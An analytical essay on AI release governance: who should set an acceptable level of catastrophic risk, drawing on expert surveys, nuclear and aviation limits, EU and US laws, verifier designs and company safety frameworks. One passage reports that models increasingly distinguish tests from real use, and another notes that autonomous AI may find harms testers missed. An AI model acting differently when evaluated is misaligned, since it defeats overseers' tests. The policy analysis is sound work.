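| the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Allowed | Allowed if other towns put up with factories whose products she uses |
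| that system is also equitable | Allowed if she gets a fair share of the advantages | Allowed on the same condition |

Hansson adds the demand for equity to address the case of a society with two classes of workers. The upper class leads a protected life, while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The fourth rule allows this arrangement because everyone gains something from it.

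Releasing an AI system is like driving in that many of the people at risk also use AI and benefit from it. But a pedestrian can become a driver and impose the same risk on others, whereas hardly anyone can release a comparable AI system. In that respect, the release is more like a factory that puts its neighbours at risk, except that the neighbours are everyone in the world and cannot move away. Hansson's later method, in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), sorts people into those who bear a risk, those who benefit and those who decide, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. An AI developer both decides and benefits, while most people at risk have no part in the decision and some will never use the product.

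A developer can fairly reply that an AI system that kills everyone would also kill its executives and their children, which gives them a reason for care that a distant factory owner lacks. However, people who face the same danger may differ on how much of it they would accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that a few political leaders or chief executives will probably make the decision, and that their careers indicate an exceptionally low aversion to this kind of risk. Humanity could then take a gamble that the average person would refuse. The paper also argues that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than an equal risk to everyone at once, because when individuals die, others survive and have children.

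A driver may put pedestrians at risk without asking each one for permission, but she does not set the speed limit. In most countries, a public body also limits what a factory may emit. These precedents show that the premise about accountability is ordinary practice, though that practice could be wrong. Chauncey Starr, an early theorist of acceptable risk, thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends once she has quantified the risk, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

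The argument from consent supports an international limit more strongly than a national one. A United States regulator answers to Americans, but an engineered pandemic would kill people everywhere. A farmer in Kenya elects neither the government in Washington nor the leaders of a company in San Francisco. Still, a national authority answers to at least some of the people at risk, and governments can negotiate with each other on behalf of their citizens.

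### How large the risk might be

The size of the risk matters because a very small one might easily pass all of Hansson's rules. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate it. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them.

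The researchers divided AI risk into 24 kinds. For each kind in which they claimed expertise, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They gave one set of estimates assuming that things carry on as before, and another assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm for four of the kinds.

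| Kind of risk | Carrying on as before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 kinds had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. Precautions lowered every estimate, but none fell below 5%.

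In the study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100bn, so a 21% chance of catastrophe includes outcomes with far fewer than a million deaths. One disaster could fall under several headings, so the percentages cannot be added up to give the chance that at least one would happen, which the study did not estimate.

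The choice of experts may have pushed the estimates up. The experts volunteered for a survey on AI risk, so they may worry about it more than their colleagues. They rated only their own subjects, and some subjects had as few as 34 raters. They also were not forecasters with a track record. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far worse disasters, such as 800 million deaths. The precautions in the second scenario were also vague, so experts may have imagined different policies.

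The study is better evidence that informed people consider the risk substantial than it is for any particular percentage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly argues that the 10% chance of doom AI researchers like to quote can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It adds that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

The experts also rated who was vulnerable and who was responsible. On nearly every risk, they considered users and the affected public highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave the affected public at most moderate responsibility. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a developer could score highly just because it is able to fix the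 problem. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the experts wanted developers to set the limit.

### The conclusion that nobody should build such systems for now

Some people think a risk of this kind justifies more than a limit on releases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be built safely. Under its proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using today's systems. The coalition would verify compliance partly by tracking AI chips.

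The proposal cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. It also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. MIRI sees the same collective action problem that led Anthropic to conclude it should not promise to stop alone. MIRI notes that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because it would happen without him, and it concluded that governments should stop everyone together.

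The case for halting the development of superintelligence can rest on the same moral principle as the case for a risk limit. A company that cannot show its reactor is safe enough does not get a licence. If nobody can bring the risk from superintelligence below a comparable limit, the same rule forbids building it. Supporters of a limit and supporters of a halt therefore disagree mainly about facts: how large the risk is, whether engineers can reduce it in time, and whether governments could detect violations.

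They may also disagree about how much harm waiting would do. A long halt would delay medicines and other benefits, and some people would die who might have lived. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle offers a way to weigh such harms when the science is unsettled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI and finds that it would justify regulation without conclusive evidence of the danger. But Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest effective way of reducing a risk. A halt meets that condition only if milder measures would fail, and people can reasonably disagree about that on the current evidence.

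### How aviation and nuclear regulators choose their numbers

Regulators have faced the question of how safe is safe enough before, and some have answered with a frequency. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from a short calculation, which European guidance for aircraft designers sets out:

- The historical record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
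- Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours.
- New designs should do no worse than that.
- Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally, which gave one per billion hours for each.

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. The limit has still worked as a target for decades because everyone designs to the same number and can argue about the evidence.

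The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. By the regulator's figures, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit is 5 in 10 million a year. A similar 0.1% goal covers cancer. The goals are meant for judging whether the detailed rules are strict enough, while engineers work with simpler targets for damage to the reactor.

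Britain's nuclear regulator uses two risk figures when applying the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. It expects new plants to meet the upper figure. It normally stops asking for improvements once a plant's risk is below the lower figure, though the operator still has a legal duty to follow the principle.

| Regulator | Event | Tolerable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| US and European aviation regulators | Any one failure that would destroy the aircraft | 1 per billion flight hours |
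| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 per year (upper); 1 in 10 million (lower) |

The United States has a little over 90 power reactors, so if each one only just met the target for core damage, the country would have such an accident about once a century.

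Experts in the Delphi study put the chance of an AI catastrophe through weapons or cyber attacks, with harm of at least a million deaths or $100bn, at 12% over five years with precautions in place. That is about 2.5% a year. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors were at Britain's upper figure, the combined chance of an accident that killed 100 people would be about 0.4% a year, roughly a sixth of the AI estimate. If the experts overestimated the risk tenfold, AI catastrophes would be somewhat less frequent than these reactor accidents, but the typical catastrophe would still be far larger.

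In both industries the company does most of the calculation and the regulator checks it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how aviation software standards require developers to document their work throughout the software's life, which lets authorities audit it. A government can therefore set a limit without estimating every risk itself. But the regulator has to actually check the company's work, which didn't always happen at Boeing.

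A public limit also doesn't guarantee an attentive regulator. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. Governments sometimes use their authority to protect an industry. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims receive money quickly but doesn't limit the damage. In the worked example, such a cap would raise the firm's break-even risk.

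### Who sets the criterion under current AI law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from those models' abilities. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice or by other means.

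The code has a separate commitment on accepting risk. A developer that signs must define risk tiers in terms of its model's capabilities, explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify that method. It must add a safety margin. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. This commitment is the closest thing in current AI law to a rule on residual risk, but the developer writes the criterion. Compared with a company's own framework, the code adds the duty to explain the criterion to a public body.

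Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15m if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50bn, the maximum would be $1.5bn. The Commission does not approve models before release, and it has no published figure for judging whether a developer's criterion is too lenient. It could still reject criteria one at a time, and those rejections might gradually amount to a public limit.

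California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of catastrophic harm. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1bn in damage, but it sets no limit on how probable one may be. A developer that published a lenient criterion and followed it would therefore comply. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation, which is small compared with the $10bn the firm earned from release in the worked example.

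New York came closer to setting a public criterion. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts have long experience with the word and would have decided what it meant. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

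| Law | Who sets the acceptance criterion | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | The developer, which must justify it to the Commission | Evaluate models, require restriction or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of turnover |
| **California's transparency act** | The developer, in a published framework | Seek penalties of up to $1m per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | The developer, in a published framework | Seek penalties of up to $1m, or $3m for repeat violations |

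The same test applies to the auditing laws that California passed in 2026 and to Illinois' SB 315. An audit keeps the developer from setting its own criterion only if the auditor applies a limit that somebody else wrote. The yearly outside check on Anthropic's procedures doesn't apply such a limit, and the White House accord of September 2026 also lets the companies set the criterion themselves.

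### Government sets the outcome and licensed bodies verify it

One design tries to combine public authority with private expertise. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version in 2023. The government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators. Each developer must buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcomes, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail to achieve them.

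Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, has a similar plan for independent verification organisations. The main differences are that developers would choose whether to take part and that those who did would gain partial protection from lawsuits. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from politics.

In principle, the design addresses both arguments for a public limit, because an elected government would set the criterion and someone other than the developer would check the estimate. Private verifiers could also pay enough to hire people a ministry could not attract, and could change their tests without waiting for a new law.

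Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that incentives undermine private verification even when the government certifies the verifiers. Developers choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier loses customers to a lenient one. Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which also had government certification. A verifier would do best by meeting the government's minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible. The developers' own customers would not necessarily object. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire codes because she might be inside when it burns, but someone who buys access to an AI model bears only a tiny part of the catastrophic risk and may prefer more features.

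Proponents mainly reply that a verifier that let dangerous systems through would lose its licence, and with it its whole business, which should deter it more than losing one customer. Hadfield and Clark's version also lets the private regulator penalise a developer, whereas Scholl says a verifier under Fathom's plan could only withdraw certification and lose the income.

The licence works well for harms that happen often. If one verifier's customers suffer twice as many data leaks as another's, the government will notice within a year or two. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient verifier this way. Suppose one approves 20 releases that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is about 82%, so the verifier will probably keep its licence. The government would have to judge verifiers on something it can observe sooner, such as how often its own testers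 get past safeguards the verifier has approved. That could work, but the government would then need some of the expertise that the design was supposed to let it do without.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to drive verifiers to improve their methods. His objection is weaker if the government assigns verifiers at random but rewards those whose methods uncover the most problems, which would keep some competition and direct it towards finding faults.

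Fathom's protection from lawsuits could also lead firms to accept more risk. In the worked example, halving the firm's expected loss doubled the risk it would accept. If certification reduces expected loss that much, the outcome standard has to be strict enough to make up for it, or the public will be less protected than before.

### Objections to a public limit

Few people in government understand how the most capable models work, and developers can pay such people far more. The shortage is less of a problem for setting the limit than for checking a developer's risk estimate, because a legislature can decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is too high without knowing how a model works. If nobody in government can check the estimate, the limit depends on the developer's honesty. A public authority would need its own specialists or outside assessors, who already have trouble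 getting the access they need.

Legislatures are also slow, and developers release new models every few months. A rule that named a particular test could be useless before it took effect. The aviation limit has lasted because it applies to how often aircraft fail, whatever technology they use. A limit on the chance and size of a catastrophe could last for the same reason. The tests would still need constant revision, which is a reason to leave them to a regulator or licensed verifiers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fast development is itself a cause of risk because legislation takes time in a democracy. The paper adds that a race encourages secrecy, which deprives the public of the information it needs to deliberate. This is a fair argument for slowing down, but it is little help to an official deciding about next month's release.

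Political pressure could corrupt a limit set by a public authority, just as revenue could corrupt one set by a developer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warns that by prioritizing military uses, United States AI policy is pushing risk thresholds towards those of autocratic states, which put the regime's survival ahead of individuals' safety. A regulator with a fixed numerical limit and protection from dismissal could resist some of this pressure. A legislature could still raise the limit, but it would have to do so openly, and voters could punish it.

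A national limit does not bind companies abroad. If American regulators stopped a release and a Chinese developer went ahead with weaker safeguards, the argument from competitors that now applies to a single firm would apply to the whole country. A government with a large market has some power over foreign developers. The EU can impose its rules on any developer that wants to sell there, wherever it is based. That power is weak against a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use, or a criminal who downloads a model from a foreign website. Only an agreement between governments would cover those cases.

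The remaining objection is that large developers may have a commercial interest in regulation, whereas Scholl assumes that every developer wants as little oversight as possible. A company may welcome a rule that burdens its rivals more. Suppose compliance costs $50m a year. A developer with revenue of $20bn spends 0.25% of it on compliance, while a newcomer with revenue of $100m spends half. The established company could sincerely support the rule on safety grounds and still gain protection from competition. This is also a conflict of interest, and it affects the advice governments receive from the companies that know most.

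Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to the American cigarette executives who met in 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to call for more research. He argues that AI companies facing regulation instead fill the debate with potential future risks. If he is right, some of the alarm that supports a public limit comes from the companies it would bind. But a danger may be real whatever a company's motive for mentioning it, and many of the people who warn about it have no commercial interest in doing so.

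Lawmakers can write the rules to reduce the advantage to large companies. California applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, so a small newcomer avoids the paperwork. Such an exemption makes less sense for a limit on the risk itself, because a small company's model could help someone make a biological weapon just as well as a large company's could. If a newcomer could not afford to prove its model safe, the state could pay for the assessment and keep the limit the same for everyone.

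## Whether an acceptable level of risk can be stated and checked

A limit on risk protects people only if someone other than the developer can tell whether a release meets it. The three views about who should decide disagree mainly about whether that is possible. If the criterion is measurable and fixed in advance, an outsider can check the decision, and who makes it matters less. But someone has to interpret a phrase such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently low" for every release, and that person effectively decides how much danger the public bears.

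Uncertainty about AI risk can support arguments both for and against leaving the decision to the developer. Defenders of internal checks can argue that the science is too young for a fixed rule, so the people who know the system best should use their judgement. Supporters of a public limit can answer that a company that profits from release shouldn't make a decision that depends so heavily on judgement. An outside assessor can show that a developer misread a test, but can only offer another opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

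Most proposals rely on one of four criteria: a probability of a stated harm, a capability threshold, a limit on marginal risk, or a safety case that somebody judges sufficient. Each allows a developer to make choices in its own favour without stating anything false.

### A probability of a stated harm

Aviation and nuclear regulators use criteria that limit how often a specified event may happen. The weak point is the estimate of that frequency, which the developer compares with the limit.

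Suppose the limit is a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and five experts give the developer these estimates: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.5%. The release passes if the developer uses the median, or middle answer, which is 0.4%, but fails if it uses the mean, which is 0.6%. Both are honest summaries. The developer could also lower the estimate by choosing different experts, leaving out a route to catastrophe that nobody knows how to estimate, or stating the risk per model when it releases four models a year. Whoever sets the limit therefore also has to specify how the risk is to be estimated.

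Researchers have begun to develop methods for quantifying AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a specific scenario and uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate what the risk would be if language models weren't used. It then estimates how much AI adds to that risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for several kinds of cyber attack, including ransomware attacks on small companies. Ransomware is common enough to leave a record, whereas there is no such record of people losing control of an AI system, so an estimate of that risk depends much more on opinion.

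### A capability threshold

Testers can observe what a model does, which makes a capability threshold easier to check than a probability. But drawing a conclusion about safety from a test result requires several assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, discuss three that apply to existing models: the testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

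The last assumption leaves a developer the most room. "Our testers could not get the model to do this" is true whether they tried for a day or for three months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can also make the result less reliable. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They think this may be feasible for misuse by people, but doubt it is for AI systems acting on their own, which may find ways to cause harm that no tester considered.

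A developer can also redefine the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares successive versions of two companies' frameworks. One version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the next referred only to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. These changes made the frameworks harder to check, but they do not prove a commercial motive, since a company may decide that its first threshold was poor.

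A precise threshold doesn't show that a risk is acceptable if nobody knows how the number relates to harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, xAI's August framework required the company's models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a published test called MASK. The institute noted that neither figure was tied to a specific way of causing harm. At a rate of exactly 1 in 20, someone who asked a restricted question in 20 different ways would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming that each attempt was independent, though they might still lack the skill to use it.

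### Marginal risk

A limit on marginal risk caps the risk that a release adds to a chosen baseline. This is reasonable because withholding a model does little good if everyone can already get equivalent help elsewhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favors this approach for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyber attacks, provided the limit is on the absolute increase in risk. A percentage limit would treat a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks the same as a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, although the first means far more deaths.

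Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle in European transport regulation, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model is added to those already in use, so their risks can add up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule allows each release to add up to a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and five developers each release a model that adds 0.4%. If the risks are independent, the combined yearly chance of catastrophe is about 2% (1 − 0.996^5), four times the limit for a single release. If each developer released three such models and all of them stayed in use, the total would be 5.8%, even though every developer had followed the rule and reported its risks accurately.

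The result depends on the baseline. If regulators measured every release against the world before any of the five models, the second release would bring the total to 0.8% and fail. If the baseline included whatever was already on the market, the total would restart from zero with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk.

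Developers know about this problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls it "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The forum also objects to a fixed baseline, because careful developers could fall behind if others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. In the example, a fixed baseline would also make the second developer fail largely because of the first developer's risk.

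A limit on the total risk would avoid both problems. If the five developers together may add 0.5%, each gets about 0.1%, and every release exceeds its share. Aviation regulators divided their allowance among an aircraft's possible failures in the same way. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for the components of an AI system. Dividing a budget among rival companies would require an authority above them, because each company would want a larger share and newcomers would also need shares.

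The five risks might not be independent. If the models are equally capable and an attacker needs only one of them, the total added risk is 0.4%, but withdrawing any single model would not reduce it. Each developer can then truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is zero. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also considers the case where companies count the models they expect competitors to release when they estimate marginal risk. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

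Developers currently choose their own baselines. OpenAI measures one of its tiers against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind measures its threshold for weapons against a world without generative AI. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind also began allowing comparisons with competitors' models to justify a release in September 2025.

Risks add up within a single company, as they do across the five developers. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety frameworks usually accept or reject each kind of risk separately and rarely explain how to combine them. A model with an independent 0.4% risk in each of five areas would pass five separate tests but carry a total risk of about 2%.

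### A safety case and its opponent

A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence, which makes it the most flexible of the four criteria. It is also the easiest to satisfy if its objective is vague, because a reader can hardly show that a case fails to establish "acceptable" safety, as they could if the objective were a yearly risk below one in ten million. The developer also chooses the scope of the case, the evidence to include and the objections to answer.

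Someone writing a safety case knows the desired conclusion from the start, so even a sincere writer may fall into confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar weakness. The company followed up selectively with staff whose answers implied a higher risk, so it was less likely to discover answers that mistakenly implied a lower one.

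Ziosi and colleagues add that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies. Safety cases are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and they cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified. Readers could then trust a long and careful document more than they should.

One remedy for confirmation bias is to assign someone to argue that the system is not safe. This opponent would need the same evidence as the team that wrote the safety case, enough time before the decision, and pay that didn't depend on the launch. Their written objections should go to the decision-maker without passing through that team. This works better than asking colleagues for comments, because an opponent who finds nothing wrong has to explain where they looked.

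An assigned opponent can still become a formality. Colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object, and the executive who reads both documents may still want to launch. Companies could at least test how critically reviewers read by planting errors in a safety case and counting how many they catch. While developing its method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gave a cyber security expert twelve estimates to review, three of which it had falsified along with their reasoning.

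Few companies have anyone whose role is to challenge management's decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on whether their frameworks provide for such people. OpenAI, NVIDIA and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest at 50%, and seven developers scored 10% or less.

The table compares the four criteria.

| Criterion | What an outsider could check | What a developer could adjust truthfully | What would limit that freedom |
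|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of a stated harm** | The estimate against the limit, and how the developer reached it | Experts, method of averaging, period covered, routes to harm left out | A fixed method of estimation |
| **Capability threshold** | Test results, by repeating the tests | Tasks, testing effort, definition of the threshold | Published assumptions and a minimum testing effort |
| **Marginal risk** | The comparison with the baseline | The baseline | A baseline with a fixed date and a limit on the total |
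| **Safety case** | The reasoning and the evidence | Scope, choice of evidence, meaning of "sufficient" | A numerical objective and an assigned opponent |

A developer can change whether a release passes by adjusting the safety margin. If the estimated risk is 0.4% and the limit is 0.5%, the release passes when the developer allows for the true risk being a fifth higher than the estimate, but fails when the developer allows for it being twice as high. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often apply their thresholds without any margin.

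### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues first published their evaluation in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. Within each group, they gave more weight to criteria they considered more important. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

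Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science.

The scores for setting a risk tolerance were worse. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. The other nine companies, including Anthropic, the overall leader, scored below 10%. Most companies described the harm they wanted to prevent, and some did so quite precisely, such as xAI, which specified more than a hundred deaths or over $1bn in damage from certain kinds of attack. But no company combined the severity of a harm with the probability it would accept. None documented how it had set its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it.

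These scores measure what the companies published, so a developer with strict private limits would score badly, and one that published a very lenient limit could score well. The benchmark is demanding because it comes largely from industries with decades of practice, and three of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, helped write it. This could affect the overall ranking, but it matters less for the finding on probabilities, because anyone can check the frameworks for such figures.

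Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite. Collman, Rogero and Brewer had pointed out the same gap earlier, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five frameworks that MIRI published in April 2025 as the three writers' own opinion. They complained that none of the five stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable, or set out a plan to quantify its estimates.

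The 2026 frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't address the complaint, because none gives a probability. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly address it by giving readers a conclusion to dispute, but a conclusion such as "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice also allows developers to estimate risk in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", instead of numbers.

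### The dispute over numbers

Developers reply, with some justification, that a number would be falsely precise. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from how frequently components have failed. The Frontier Model Forum explains that estimates of AI risk are more qualitative because the uncertainty is greater, and that the available numbers often come from asking experts. Many of the dangers also involve attackers, who can change their methods in response to a safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues, who are not defending the companies, agree that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who compare very different risks.

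Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires a number, even if it is a guess, and that engineers should update it as they learn more. They point out that NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. A developer that is very unsure can publish a range.

A company that refuses to state how much risk it will accept still has a limit. If it would release a model at a 0.01% risk of catastrophe but not at 10%, its limit is somewhere between the two, and it applies that limit whenever it approves a launch. If nobody writes the limit down, it can rise from one release to the next unnoticed, perhaps even by the people who apply it.

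The charge of false precision applies much more to the estimate of risk than to the limit, because the limit is a choice. The difficulty is in showing that a model meets the limit. If an honest estimate ranges from 0.01% to 3%, it doesn't show whether the model meets a limit of 0.5%. But with a numerical limit, the developer has to explain why it is going ahead when much of the range is above the limit, which it would not have to do if it had only called the risk "low".

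Defenders of judgement could answer that companies would simply produce estimates below such a limit. The example of the five experts shows how easily they could do this. That is a good reason to have someone other than the company make the estimate, or at least choose the method, but it doesn't justify leaving the limit unstated.

Collman and colleagues suspect that the companies avoid numbers because an honest total would look reckless and frighten investors and legislators. But a company with nothing to hide might also avoid them because it doesn't know the total. The missing figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, writes that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit ultimately requires public discussion, so it does not claim that the choice of limit belongs to developers.

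### What an outsider can check today

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework and compare it with the previous version. Outside auditors can check whether the developer followed its own procedures. California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is especially hard to show that a developer broke a promise to do something "where appropriate".

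An outsider can check test results if they have the test and sufficient access to the model. For example, researchers could repeat xAI's measurement on MASK, but xAI's biology and chemistry questions come from an internal test. An assessor inside the company can also see how hard the testers tried and which results they left out.

None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has published a limit on the probability of catastrophe, so nobody outside these companies can check whether a release stays below it. No single company's framework can show whether the combined risk from all companies is tolerable.

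A standard for safeguards could be checkable much sooner. It might require that independent testers, working for a fixed number of weeks on the same model customers receive, get past the safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts at specified dangerous tasks. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for measurable standards of this kind, although xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions comes close to such a standard. Somebody would still have to choose the 1% threshold, and the result wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe, but a developer and its critics could run the same test and agree on whether the model had passed.

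## Whether a financial stake distorts safety judgements

A developer can influence whether a release passes without stating anything false, for instance by choosing the experts, the baseline or the safety margin. It doesn't follow that money leads developers to make those choices in their own favour. The best evidence on whether money would have this effect comes from other industries, where researchers have compared people who had a financial stake with people who didn't, or the same people under different arrangements.

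### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, a state in western India, requires factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The state's High Court introduced the system in 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

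Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, despite safeguards that were sensible on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no auditor could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that its review of them was mostly a formality.

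Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed in the usual system, and the researchers randomly placed the others in a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
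- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

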